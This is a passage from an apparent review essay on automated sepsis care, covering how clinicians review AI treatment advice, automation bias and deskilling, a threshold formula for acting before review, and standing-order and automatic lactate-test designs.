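The 31.8% is a rough estimate of how the model would have done alone, so review added almost 25 percentage points. It is less clear that the model helped the physicians, since the difference between the 56.3% they achieved with its advice and the 47.1% they achieved without it could be due to chance.

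A single recommendation raised how often the physicians chose exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. It helped that they often moved one step away from a poor recommendation, for example by keeping the fluid and changing the vasopressor. These nearby choices were far more likely to be top-rated than choices further away.

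The cases were deliberately difficult, and the model was weakest on such cases. In the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis, its recommendations scored better overall than the treatment doctors had given, but that score is a statistical estimate, and nobody used the recommendations to treat these patients. Clinician review would probably add less in routine cases.

### When wrong advice makes doctors worse

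Other experiments show that doctors do worse with wrong advice than with none. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

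Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found a smaller effect in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

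*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a more recent trial, which tested whether training protects doctors from errors in AI advice. The researchers recruited physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and randomly assigned them to receive advice with or without errors. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower.

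The newsletter AI-Rx reports average scores of 73.3% with flawed advice and 84.9% with error-free advice, and says that only three of the six cases contained errors. If the other three cases were unaffected, accuracy fell by about 23 percentage points on the flawed ones. But both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the gap reflects both the harm of bad advice and the benefit of good advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat even though it did not prevent the errors.

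The kind of error probably explains much of the difference between these results and the London simulation. A huge dose of vasopressor looks wrong to any intensive care doctor who has just examined the patient. A mammogram rating or a well-written diagnosis can be wrong and still look plausible. A mistaken sepsis order from an automated system would often look plausible too. Antibiotics for a feverish patient look sensible even if the fever has a cause other than infection, so a reviewer who only reads the order has little reason to object.

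One trial in real clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a classification program could tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The program did little better than chance, so the doctors did not seem to be copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would look just as similar if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison does not measure whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

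### Whether explanations help

The experiments offer little evidence that showing doctors the reasons for a recommendation helps them notice a bad one, although developers often propose such explanations as a remedy. In Jabbour's study, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 9 percentage points with an explanation and 11 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, examined how the doctors in the London simulation used the AI's explanations. The screen showed four types of explanation, including the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation. Doctors looked at an explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the study, with only 19 doctors, was too small to tell whether the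 difference was real. They rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of each type did not match how much they had looked at it.

Explanations may increase clinicians' confidence without improving their judgement. In the 24-clinician study, explanations made the advice seem more useful and the clinicians more confident, but the clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time whether or not they saw an explanation. An explanation can describe only the data the software used, so it can't reveal that the woman's lungs are filling with fluid if nobody has recorded it.

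### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers need to be able to do the task themselves, and automation may take away the practice they need to keep that skill. Gitau (2026) makes this argument in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* about specialists who examine bone marrow under a microscope. If software handles the routine slides, the specialists see fewer of them and may gradually become worse at recognising the software's errors.

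The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. They looked only at examinations done without the software, in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after.

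The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point something out, which would be easier to reverse.

There is no comparable study in sepsis, but if software started treatment for every flagged patient, junior doctors would get less practice at working out who has sepsis. They would still need that skill for the patients the software missed.

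### Watching for rare failures

Human-on-the-loop designs depend most on sustained attention, because treatment goes ahead unless someone stops it. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) cite 1990s research on how operators of automated systems can lose track of a situation they no longer control themselves.

Suppose a doctor gets ten notices of automatic sepsis orders a night, and one order in 200 is dangerous. She would see a dangerous order about every 20 nights, after closing 199 notices that needed no action. By then she would have come to expect that closing a notice is safe, much as staff learn to ignore alerts after many false alarms. More accurate software would make dangerous orders even rarer, which might make her less likely to catch the next one.

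None of the experiments tested how well doctors catch rare errors. The advice was unsafe in a third of the London cases, wrong in 12 of the 40 later mammograms and, according to the newsletter, flawed in half of the ChatGPT cases. Doctors who meet errors that often have good reason to stay alert, so a hospital can't use the 83% from London to estimate how often a doctor would stop a bad order when only one in 200 is bad. Researchers could measure this in a simulation by showing doctors hundreds of recommendations over several weeks, with a dangerous one among them.

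### Weak by nature or weak by design

Some researchers conclude that human review is generally an unreliable safeguard. Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase "human in the loop" can make a system look safe when nobody has shown that the human has any effect. They cite an analysis of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse when the AI was better than the people, and to improve results when the AI was not. The London doctors' tendency to stop safe doses shows how human review could worsen the results of a more accurate system. But a doctor and an AI together can do worse than the better of the two and still do better than the doctor alone, so these results don't mean that a hospital should remove either one.

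Others blame the design of the review. Gitau recommends showing how confident the system is, requiring doctors to confirm recommendations explicitly, making it easy to disagree and auditing errors. The 228-physician experiment supports the general idea that design matters. Physicians who saw one recommended treatment did clearly better than those who saw options to avoid, even though the advice came from the same model.

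It is harder to say which design works best. Less prescriptive advice should in theory leave doctors freer to think. In an earlier experiment, *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians made unbiased decisions about mental health emergencies by themselves, but prescriptive recommendations from a biased algorithm swayed them. In the sepsis experiment, however, the most direct format did best. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation takes little effort to read, which leaves more attention for the patient.

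Bad design explains some of the failures, but probably not all. Doctors can be effective reviewers when they have examined the patient and formed their own view, and can see that the proposed dose is far from it. A hospital can arrange for this, for example by asking doctors to record their own assessment before the software shows its advice. No design in these experiments reliably protected doctors from plausible-looking errors, and none was tested on rare errors.

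### From the simulation suite to the ward

The London doctors had no time pressure and no other patients to look after. In the 228-physician experiment, the typical decision took 106 seconds, presumably without interruption. A doctor on a ward may be treating someone else when the order appears, and may give it only the few seconds that a typical pop-up gets, so she would probably catch fewer errors than the doctors in the simulation.

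Some features of a real ward could help a clinician catch a system's mistakes. She can examine a real patient instead of a mannequin and return an hour later to see whether the treatment is working, whereas each patient in the simulation needed only one decision. A nurse or pharmacist may also question the order before the patient receives the drug. The London doctors knew that researchers were watching and that nobody could be hurt, which could have made them either more careful or less careful.

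A hospital therefore needs figures from its own wards. It could record how long clinicians spend on each order, how often they change it and whether they have seen the patient, then ask independent doctors to check a sample of the charts. An approval rate of 99% could mean that the software is nearly always right or that nobody is reading the orders, and the hospital can find out which only from the chart review.

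## When acting at once is better than waiting

Even a reviewer who catches every mistake takes time, and a patient with sepsis goes untreated during the review. Whether the review is worth the delay depends on how likely the patient is to have sepsis, how much an hour's delay harms people who have it, and how much the treatment harms people who don't. Medicine has an old formula for weighing these factors, and a few extra terms adapt it to software that could act before anyone reviews the case.

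### The treatment threshold

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American doctors, worked out how sure a doctor needs to be of a diagnosis before treating it. Suppose a treatment does an amount of good B for a patient who has the disease and an amount of harm h to one who does not. If the probability of disease is p, the expected good is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × h. Treating is better than not treating when the good is larger, which is the case when:

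p > h ÷ (h + B)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. A doctor should then treat a patient who has a 15% chance of the disease, even though most such patients don't have it.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of testing first, which gives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one the doctor neither tests nor treats, above the upper one she treats without testing, and in between she tests and acts on the result. A clinician's review of an order generated by software is much like a test, since it adds information, takes time and can be wrong.

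### Adding the wait for a reviewer

When software flags a patient, the choice is usually between treating now and treating later, once a clinician has agreed. Comparing the two requires a few more quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Probability that the flagged patient has sepsis |
| d | Hours the patient waits for review |
| b | Benefit lost for each hour of delay, if the patient has sepsis |
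| B | Full benefit of treatment, if the patient has sepsis |
| m | Chance that the reviewer wrongly withholds treatment from a patient with sepsis |
| h | Harm of treating a patient who does not have sepsis |
| s | Chance that the reviewer prevents that needless treatment |

If the patient has sepsis, waiting costs something whatever the reviewer decides. She approves the treatment with probability 1 − m, and the patient has then lost b × d to the delay. With probability m she wrongly refuses, and the patient loses the whole benefit B. If the patient does not have sepsis, acting at once does harm h, and waiting gives the reviewer a chance s of preventing it. Weighting each side by how likely it is, acting at once is better when:

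p[(1 − m)bd + mB] > (1 − p)sh

With a perfect reviewer (m = 0 and s = 1), this reduces to p > h ÷ (h + bd). This is Pauker and Kassirer's threshold, except that the smaller benefit of getting treatment d hours sooner replaces the full benefit of treatment, while the harm term is unchanged.

Whether someone can review the case makes a large difference to when a system should act. Suppose that antibiotics lower the risk of death by 5 percentage points in patients with sepsis, that each hour of delay reduces this benefit by 0.4 points, and that needless treatment does as much harm as a 0.5-point rise in the risk of death. If no reviewer is available, antibiotics are worth giving when the chance of sepsis is above 9%. If a reviewer who is always right can check the case in an hour, giving antibiotics at once is better than waiting only when the chance is above 56%. A patient with a 30% chance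 of sepsis should therefore get antibiotics at once unless such a reviewer is available.

### Two illustrative patients

In the two invented cases below, the reviewer is always right and takes one hour. Benefit and harm are measured in percentage points of mortality, so h = 1 means a harm as bad as a 1-in-100 chance of dying.

The software has flagged a patient on an ordinary ward. His chance of sepsis is 14.5%, the positive predictive value per stay at Tufts. *The Timing of Early Antibiotics and Hospital Mortality in Sepsis* (Liu, Fielding-Singh and colleagues, 2017) estimated that each hour of delay raises the risk of death by 0.4 percentage points in "severe sepsis", the older name for infection with organ dysfunction. Treating him an hour sooner therefore lowers his expected risk of death by 0.145 × 0.4, or 0.058 points. Dividing by the 0.855 chance that he does not have sepsis gives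 the most harm that acting first can justify, which is about 0.07 points, or one death or equally serious harm for every 1,500 or so people treated needlessly.

The other patient is probably in septic shock, with an assumed 60% chance of sepsis. Liu and colleagues estimate that each hour of delay in shock raises the risk of death by 1.8 percentage points. The same calculation (0.6 × 1.8 ÷ 0.4) gives a limit of 2.7 points, or one death for every 37 people treated needlessly. The limit is 40 times higher than for the ward patient because sepsis is more likely and delay is more dangerous.

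Real reviewers make mistakes, and each one strengthens the case for acting first. The next table shows how much these mistakes change the limits on h. It assumes that when a reviewer wrongly refuses treatment, someone notices and the patient gets it six hours after the alert, so B is six times b.

| Quality of review | Limit for the ward patient | Limit in probable shock |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (s = 1, m = 0) | 0.07 | 2.7 |
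| Prevents half of needless treatments (s = 0.5, m = 0) | 0.14 | 5.4 |
| Refuses one in ten patients with sepsis (s = 1, m = 0.1) | 0.10 | 4.1 |
| Like clinicians using TREWS (s = 0.75, m = 0.29) | 0.22 | 8.8 |

The last row comes from the Johns Hopkins data, where clinicians did not confirm the alert for about 29% of patients with sepsis and 75% of patients without sepsis. The clinicians were recording whether they thought the patient had sepsis, which isn't quite the same as approving a drug.

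The length of the wait, d, matters just as much. With a perfect reviewer, the limit is proportional to d, so if a nurse can reach the patient in ten minutes instead of an hour, the limit for probable shock falls from 2.7 points to 0.45. A hospital can get most of the benefit of acting at once by making review faster.

Acting sooner also helps only patients whom nobody has recognised yet. If a doctor has already ordered the antibiotic, b is zero. In the Michigan test of version 1 of the Epic model, doctors did not give prompt antibiotics to 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model caught. If the same share applied to the ward patient, his limit would drop from 0.07 points to about 0.015, or one death per 7,000 needless treatments. Some wrongly flagged patients would also be on antibiotics already, which would raise the limit somewhat. Recognition probably matters even more in shock,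 because very low blood pressure tends to bring a doctor to the bedside with or without software.

### What an hour's delay costs

Both values of b come from the records of 35,000 patients at 21 emergency departments in Northern California, all of whom received antibiotics within six hours of registration. Liu and colleagues found that each hour of delay was associated with 9% higher odds of death after adjustment, but 11% lower odds in the raw data. Doctors treat the sickest patients first, and those who got antibiotics in the first hour had the highest death rate, 11.4%.

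As the researchers adjusted for more of the differences between patients, the odds ratio per hour rose from 0.89 to 0.96, then to 1.08 and 1.09. An estimate that changes direction like this depends heavily on how well the adjustment works. If the records left out some of what made the patients treated early look so ill, the true increase in the odds is more than 9% per hour of delay. The true increase could also be smaller, because patients who got early antibiotics may also have had early fluids and closer attention, and Liu and colleagues could not adjust for other treatments.

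*Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality* reports that, in a separate study of children in New York, those who received cultures, antibiotics and fluid within an hour had 41% lower odds of death. For antibiotics alone within an hour, the odds were 22% lower, but this difference could have been due to chance.

The harm from delay may not be the same for every hour either. Patients in California who got antibiotics in the third, fourth or fifth hour had similar odds of death, and Liu and colleagues conclude that modest delays may do little harm when the diagnosis is uncertain. *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality* lists the assumption that each hour of delay does equal harm among four common weaknesses of such studies. The others are including patients with very long delays, mixing sepsis with septic shock,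 and adjusting for too few differences between patients. The California study avoided the first two of these, but using a single value of b still means assuming that every hour does equal harm.

Seymour and colleagues (2017) studied nearly 50,000 adults at 149 hospitals in New York State, which requires hospitals to follow a sepsis protocol. In *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, they report that each hour's delay in antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of death. They measured the delay from when staff began the protocol, as *Time to treatment and mortality for clinical sepsis subtypes* explains, so a clinician had already recognised sepsis in every patient. The result is weak evidence about patients whom only the software has noticed.

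*The association between antibiotic delay intervals and hospital mortality* (2021) separates the time a doctor takes to order antibiotics from the time staff take to give them. The median was 2.7 hours from triage to order and 0.6 hours from order to infusion. Both delays were associated with death, but mortality was significantly higher than among patients with no delay only when the order took more than six hours or the infusion more than an hour and a half. An hour spent waiting for a reviewer would usually fall within those limits, though the study could have missed a smaller effect.

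Rothrock and colleagues pooled 13 observational studies with more than 33,000 patients, according to the American Pharmacists Association's *Study suggests practitioners may want to wait before giving antibiotics for sepsis*. They found no significant difference in deaths between patients who got antibiotics within an hour and those who got them after one to three hours. NEJM Journal Watch notes that the studies were of low quality and measured time from different starting points.

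All this leaves b uncertain even before anyone applies it to software. The confidence interval for severe sepsis is 0.1 to 0.8 points an hour, so the ward patient's limit could be between 0.02 and 0.14. For shock, the interval is 0.8 to 3.0 points an hour, and the limit is between 1.2 and 4.5.

### Antibiotics in the ambulance

A randomised trial avoids the problem of doctors treating the sickest patients first. In the Dutch PHANTASi trial, ambulance nurses gave antibiotics before a hospital doctor had seen the patient. Alam, Oskam and colleagues (2017), in *Prehospital antibiotics in the ambulance for sepsis*, report on 2,672 patients with a suspected infection, an abnormal temperature, and a fast heart rate or fast breathing. The plan was for nurses to give half the patients 2 grams of ceftriaxone, a common antibiotic, on the way to hospital, while the rest received usual care.

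The ambulance group got antibiotics about 96 minutes sooner. After 28 days, about 8% of patients in each group had died. The death rate was 0.37 percentage points lower with early antibiotics, with a confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

This is consistent with the California estimate. At 0.4 points an hour, 96 minutes would lower the death rate by about 0.6 points, well inside the interval. Alam and colleagues had planned for a reduction of at least 6 points, because they expected far more deaths. Detecting a difference of 0.6 points at this death rate would take more than 50,000 patients. Only 103 patients in the trial had septic shock, too few to show whether speed matters more for them.

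Some ambulance staff also undermined the randomisation. They were so keen to give antibiotics that they opened envelopes until they found one assigning the patient to treatment, which is why that group had 398 more patients. The two groups still looked alike at the start, and an analysis of two regions where the group sizes were more even gave similar results.

The nurses were much better at identifying patients with sepsis than warning software is. Experts who reviewed the charts found that only 41 of the 2,672 patients had a diagnosis other than sepsis, under the broader definition then in use. Giving antibiotics 96 minutes sooner made no measurable difference in this group, where nearly everyone had an infection, so the average benefit would be even smaller among patients flagged by software, six out of seven of whom do not have sepsis.

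Prescott and colleagues cite another randomised trial, which tested a one-hour treatment bundle in 872 emergency patients. Patients given the bundle received antibiotics 73 minutes sooner. Their relative risk of death was 0.81, but the interval ran from 0.48 to 1.39, which includes both a lower and a higher risk. ContagionLive (2025) reports that Philippon and colleagues, who reanalysed 1-BED, a trial of such a bundle, still recommend antibiotics within an hour, even in a mixed population where some patients have no confirmed infection.

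### The guideline as an act-or-wait rule

The antibiotic deadlines in the 2026 guideline follow the same logic as the formula. For possible sepsis, the guideline recommends antibiotics at once if the patient is in shock, because a high b makes up for a low p, and allows up to three hours if the patient is not. Prescott and colleagues explain that the link between early antibiotics and survival was strongest and most consistent in shock, and that they had to weigh this against the harm of treating patients without an infection.

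In its new advice on ambulances, the panel suggests giving antibiotics on the way to hospital to patients with probable or definite sepsis and low blood pressure, if a hospital assessment is more than an hour away. This is an even closer match, because those conditions correspond to a high p, a high b and a long d. The panel adds that an ambulance service should do this only if it already has a structured way of screening for sepsis.

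Waiting is also pointless if it brings no new information. Prescott and colleagues quote an international group of experts who advise giving antibiotics without delay for possible sepsis when tests that could rule out other causes aren't readily available and concern about infection persists. In the formula, s is then close to zero. It would also be close to zero on a ward where the reviewer approves orders without seeing the patient or getting any information the software lacked.

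A risk score alone rarely qualifies a patient for immediate antibiotics. If 14.5% of flagged patients have sepsis, each of them is more likely to have something else. The panel calls sepsis "unlikely" in such cases, which means holding off on antibiotics unless the patient is in shock. The panel doubts that anyone will run trials large enough to improve the weak evidence for these timings.

### What needless antibiotics do

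The harm h is even harder to estimate than b. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the harms of indiscriminate antibiotics "remain incompletely characterized". The possible harms include allergic reactions, organ damage and *C. difficile* infection, which became slightly more common on the SCREEN wards with visible alerts.

In PHANTASi, none of the roughly 1,520 patients who received ceftriaxone in the ambulance had a serious adverse event such as anaphylactic shock, a life-threatening allergic reaction. The true rate is therefore probably below 0.2%, but a trial of this size can't show whether the harm falls below the ward patient's limit of 0.07 percentage points of mortality. The result also depends on nurses checking for allergies first. The trial excluded 53 people with a suspected allergy to penicillin or ceftriaxone, and software can do the same only if someone has recorded the allergy.

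Antibiotics also kill bacteria that protect the patient. Prescott told CHEST Physician that drugs which deplete the gut's normal bacteria have consequences "associated with worse outcomes", and that doctors had not thought much about these effects before. Antibiotic resistance harms other patients, so the harm (h) estimated for any one patient does not include it.

Rules that reward speed can increase antibiotic use across a health service. According to the commentary *Sepsis: personalization v protocolization?*, England's financial incentive for giving antibiotics within an hour of diagnosing sepsis markedly increased their use in emergency departments. The increase included powerful drugs that the same scheme was meant to restrict. An earlier American attempt to report how quickly hospitals treated pneumonia was withdrawn, partly because of antibiotic overuse.

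An unnecessary dose of antibiotics can also make the mistake harder to discover. In PHANTASi, 25% of urine cultures from the ambulance group grew bacteria, compared with 37% under usual care, which suggests that a single dose affected the results. A doctor who reviews the case later may not know whether a negative culture means the patient had no infection or the drug hid it, and may continue the antibiotic to be safe.

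For the patient in probable shock, the uncertainty about h hardly matters. Even with the lowest plausible b, waiting an hour for a perfect reviewer would be better only if a first dose caused at least one death for every 83 people treated needlessly. For the ward patient, acting at once would be better only if h were tiny, and it would have to be smaller still once patients already being treated are excluded from the calculation. The evidence does not show that h is that small, so a flag alone does not justify starting antibiotics.

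### Fluids and the failing heart

Of all treatments, fluid is the easiest to imagine doing harm after a mistaken diagnosis, because it can back up into the lungs of a patient whose heart is failing. The studies doctors cite on this risk are more reassuring than one might expect, but most of them involved a different kind of patient.

Prescott and colleagues describe an analysis of emergency patients with sepsis or septic shock in which those who did not receive 30 mL/kg of fluid within three hours were more likely to die. This was also true of patients with heart failure. In records from 612 American hospitals, patients who received a moderate volume, typically 4 litres, died less often than those who received about 1.6 litres or about 6.1 litres. The panel says that fluid usually does harm only at volumes far larger than it recommends, such as more than 50 mL/kg.

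All those patients had sepsis. Fluid may well help a patient who has both heart failure and sepsis, but a patient whose heart failure only looks like sepsis would not benefit. Software that acts on false flags would treat many patients of the second kind, and the studies of sepsis patients don't measure what happens to them. Alam and colleagues required an abnormal temperature partly to keep patients with heart failure out of their trial.

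The benefit of speed is also less clear for fluid than for antibiotics. In New York, each hour's delay in completing the first large infusion was associated with only 1% higher odds of death, and the confidence interval included no effect. This finding has the same weaknesses as the one about antibiotics, but it gives little reason to skip a bedside check that takes a few minutes. A trial designed by Scales and colleagues should give better answers. According to IVTeam, it randomises ambulance patients with sepsis to early antibiotics and early fluids in a combined design, so that researchers can measure the two effects separately.

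### Which actions can go first

Because b and h differ so much between treatments, one rule for a whole sepsis bundle would be too slow for some steps or too hasty for others. The table ranks the five main actions by how readily software could start them before a clinician agrees. The order is a judgement based on urgency, harm and how easily staff can undo a mistake.

| Action | Cost of an hour's delay | Harm if needless | Can staff undo it? |
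|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lactate test | Later information | A blood draw and perhaps a misleading result | Little to undo |
| 2. Blood cultures | Small, unless antibiotics start first | A blood draw and perhaps a contaminated sample | Mostly |
| 3. Antibiotics | Probably large in shock, small and uncertain otherwise | Allergy, *C. difficile*, resistance, obscured cultures | They can stop later doses but not take back the first |
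| 4. Fluids | Uncertain | Fluid in the lungs, above all if the heart is failing | Slowly |
| 5. Vasopressors | Large in unstable shock, unproven otherwise | Irregular heartbeat, tissue damage if the drug leaks | The drug wears off in minutes, but an injury may last |

A lactate test comes first because its main effect is to change p. A high result makes sepsis and shock more likely, and a normal one gives the clinician a reason to look for another cause. The result arrives while she is still on her way, so the wait for her review also produces information.

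Cultures are nearly as safe, but a sample can pick up bacteria from the skin and lead to treatment for an infection the patient doesn't have. In PHANTASi, 35% of the blood cultures taken in ambulances were positive, compared with 26% in the usual care group, and Alam and colleagues suspected contamination. If software ever starts antibiotics, it should still order cultures first.

Antibiotics rank above fluids because a first dose seldom causes serious immediate harm and clinicians can cancel later doses. The Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) lists it as good practice to keep looking for other diagnoses and stop antibiotics when one is found. This limits the harm only if someone returns to the patient. In the Massachusetts General trial, doctors stopped antibiotics within 48 hours in about a third of cases, so many patients who turn out not to need them would still get several doses.

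Starting with a small volume of fluid and then examining the patient is less risky than ordering the full guideline amount. Patients who got fluid in PHANTASi ambulances typically received 500 mL, about a quarter of the guideline amount for a 70 kg person. SCCM suggests guiding further fluid by how the circulation responds, for example to raising the patient's legs, which software can't do by itself.

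Vasopressors come last, even though they wear off fastest, because someone has to adjust the dose continually and too much is dangerous. Prescott and colleagues describe a trial in which aiming for a higher blood pressure led to more cases of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They also report complications in about 6% of patients who received the drugs through an ordinary drip in the arm or hand, though that figure is very uncertain. CLOVERS, a large trial, found no difference in deaths between starting vasopressors early and starting them later. A patient in unstable shock may need them immediately, but the clinician who identifies that state is already at the bedside and can start them.

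## Approval, veto and standing orders

A few hospitals already let software order a lactate test, the least risky of the early steps in sepsis care. Others let a nurse order it without asking a doctor, or have the software prepare an order for a doctor to sign. These designs fall between an alert alone and full autonomy, and an important difference between them is what happens if nobody responds.

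| Design | Trigger | Who acts | If nobody responds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared order | An alert, or a clinician opening an order set | A doctor signs | Nothing happens | The order sits unsigned, or the doctor signs without reading |
| Standing order | Written criteria, often after an alert | A nurse | Nothing happens | The criteria go out of date, or tests multiply |
| Automatic order | A fixed rule or a model's score | Software | The order goes ahead | The rule has a gap, or a fault goes unnoticed |
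| Order with a veto window | A fixed rule or a model's score | Software, after a set time | The order goes ahead when time runs out | Nobody looks in time |
| Automatic action with later review | A fixed rule or a model's score | Software | The action continues | The harm comes before the review |

### Prepared orders

An order set puts the tests and treatments for suspected sepsis on one screen, so that a doctor doesn't have to remember and enter each one. *Employing quality improvement methodology in sepsis* describes a university hospital that introduced one in 2013. Before then, 6.6% of ward patients with severe sepsis received the full three-hour bundle. Afterwards, 24% of patients referred to the critical care team received it, as did 45.5% of those for whom staff had used the order set.

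The study covered only 79 patients, and the hospital ran a publicity campaign at the same time. Anyone who opens a sepsis order set has already thought of sepsis, so these patients would probably have received better care than the others even without it.

One signature can also authorise a later test. Since October 2025, the sepsis order sets at Dartmouth Health in New England have included an option to repeat the lactate test if the result is abnormal, set to "Yes" by default. If the doctor leaves it at "Yes" and the first result is 2.0 mmol/L or higher, the software orders a second test for three hours after the first (Cervinski and Mercado, 2025, *Automated Lactate Reflex for Sepsis Order Set*). Marshfield Labs' *Laboratory News* (2021) describes the reverse arrangement at eight sites in Wisconsin, where one order places both tests and staff cancel the second if the first is normal.

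The two versions should give the same result when they work, but they fail differently. If the automatic step fails at Dartmouth, a patient misses a test, while at Marshfield a patient has an unnecessary one. *Lab Alert—Reflex Lactic Acid Order*, a notice to laboratory staff, describes a fault of the first kind elsewhere. The software did not recognise a lactate test that the laboratory had cancelled and reordered, so it never generated the repeat. A doctor who relied on the automatic repeat would have had no warning that it was missing.

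### Standing orders

Under a standing order, doctors have already approved the test, and a nurse decides whether the patient meets the criteria.

The University of Toledo Medical Center's *Sepsis Alert Lactate, Standing Order* (2023) combines a standing order with a risk score. When a patient outside intensive care reaches a set score, a nurse screens the patient. If the patient meets the criteria and has not had a lactate test in the past six hours, the software prompts the nurse to order one. A nurse who is highly confident that the patient does not have sepsis can suspend the alerts instead, but must give a reason.

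After ordering the test, the nurse messages the doctor, who can veto it. The doctor has no guaranteed time to do so, since the nurse may draw the blood before the doctor reads the message, but this hardly matters for a lactate test. The policy lists the hospital's chief executive and chief of staff as its approving officers. A draft revision, the University of Toledo Medical Center's *Sepsis Alert Lactate, Standing Order* (2026), extends it to the emergency department and calls the test a "reflex lactate", although a nurse still has to order it.

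Henry Ford Health, a hospital group in Michigan, gives its emergency nurses wider authority. An alert appears when a patient has one of 21 common complaints, such as fever or confusion, and at least two signs of inflammation. A nurse who suspects sepsis can then order blood counts, two blood cultures and two lactate tests three hours apart, but not antibiotics or fluids. The group's sepsis committee authorised the order set. If the triage nurse does not suspect sepsis, the alert goes to the bedside nurse for a second judgement.

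Such schemes can generate a lot of tests. In 2015 the University of Minnesota Medical Center began letting ward nurses order an immediate lactate test without a doctor when a patient's vital signs and blood counts triggered an alert. About a third of patients triggered an alert, which led to 8,835 tests over eight months, or about 36 a day. Lactate was above 2 mmol/L in 25% of tests on patients who had not had surgery, but in only 13% of tests on those who had, because an operation can cause the same signs as an infection.

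Doctors had to see only the patients with a raised lactate, which spared them about three quarters of the alerts. The filter may also have missed some cases, because a patient can have sepsis with a normal lactate. The hospital did not compare these patients with others whose nurses lacked this authority, so its figures can't show whether the extra tests saved lives.

Written criteria also need upkeep. At North York General Hospital in Toronto, almost half of the emergency department's laboratory tests came from standing orders, which Canadian hospitals call medical directives. Choosing Wisely Canada's toolkit *Give the Test a Rest* (2019) reports that some of the directives were out of date and that staff used others inappropriately. After the hospital revised them and retrained its staff, the department's total testing fell by 23% over two years. The toolkit recommends random audits every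 month and a full update every two or three years. If a patient leaves before any doctor has read the results, the hospital's directive for heart and breathing problems requires the nurse to report abnormal ones.

Standing orders should speed up testing, but the available studies changed several things at once. *The impact of a sepsis performance improvement program in the emergency department* reports that the share of patients with a lactate test rose from 46% to 73%, and the time to blood cultures fell from 42 to 24 minutes. *Promoting early identification of sepsis in hospitalized patients with nurse-led protocols* (Kleinpell, 2017) reports that staff in New Zealand completed 63% of early sepsis steps within an hour, up from 29%, after teaching, posters, audit and feedback. Neither result shows how much a nurse's authority to order tests contributes, and neither measures deaths.

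### Tests that software orders by rule

At OhioHealth's Mansfield and Shelby hospitals, software orders lactate tests without needing approval from a doctor or nurse. When a clinician orders a blood culture for a patient who has not had one ordered in the past 48 hours, the software adds a lactate test. If the result is 2 mmol/L or higher, it orders another.

A clinician has already suspected an infection and ordered a culture, so the software does not have to identify who might have sepsis. It only adds a step that the hospital wants for every such patient. This is much safer than ordering tests or drugs from a risk score alone, but it does nothing for a patient whose infection no clinician has suspected.

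Even a rule this simple can be ambiguous. OhioHealth's description puts the repeat test at three hours in one place and four in another. It also requires a first result above 2.0 in one place and at least 2 in another. A nurse could settle the question by asking a colleague, but a programmer has to choose one version, which then applies to every patient. The description does not name the person or committee that approved the rule.

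Hospitals have a practical reason to automate the repeat test. The sepsis bundle requires it when the first result is above 2.0, and American hospitals have had to report their compliance since 2015 (*Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*). *Rapid Response System Improves Sepsis Bundle Compliances and Survival in Hospital Wards* notes that staff easily forget the repeat, and links repeat testing to survival. But it also cites a study at seven American hospitals in which missed steps, most often a lactate test, were not associated with more deaths. The best time for the repeat is also unclear (Place and Labond, 2024, *Trends in Repeat Lactic Acid Timing and Patient Outcomes*). An automatic repeat will therefore improve a hospital's compliance score but may not help its patients.

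Without a limit, an automatic rule can also keep ordering tests. *Client Server and Lactic acid protocols* (Freeman, 2025), a post to a mailing list for hospital software users, describes a rule that orders another lactate test every three hours until the result is 2.0 or lower. If a patient's lactate stayed high for a reason other than sepsis, the rule could order up to eight tests a day. ARUP Consult's *Sepsis Testing*, a laboratory guide, recommends warning clinicians who repeat the test too soon. When a rule places the orders, no clinician is there to act on the warning, so the software needs a fixed maximum number of tests, after which a person has to decide whether to order more.

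### A committee's rule and a learned model

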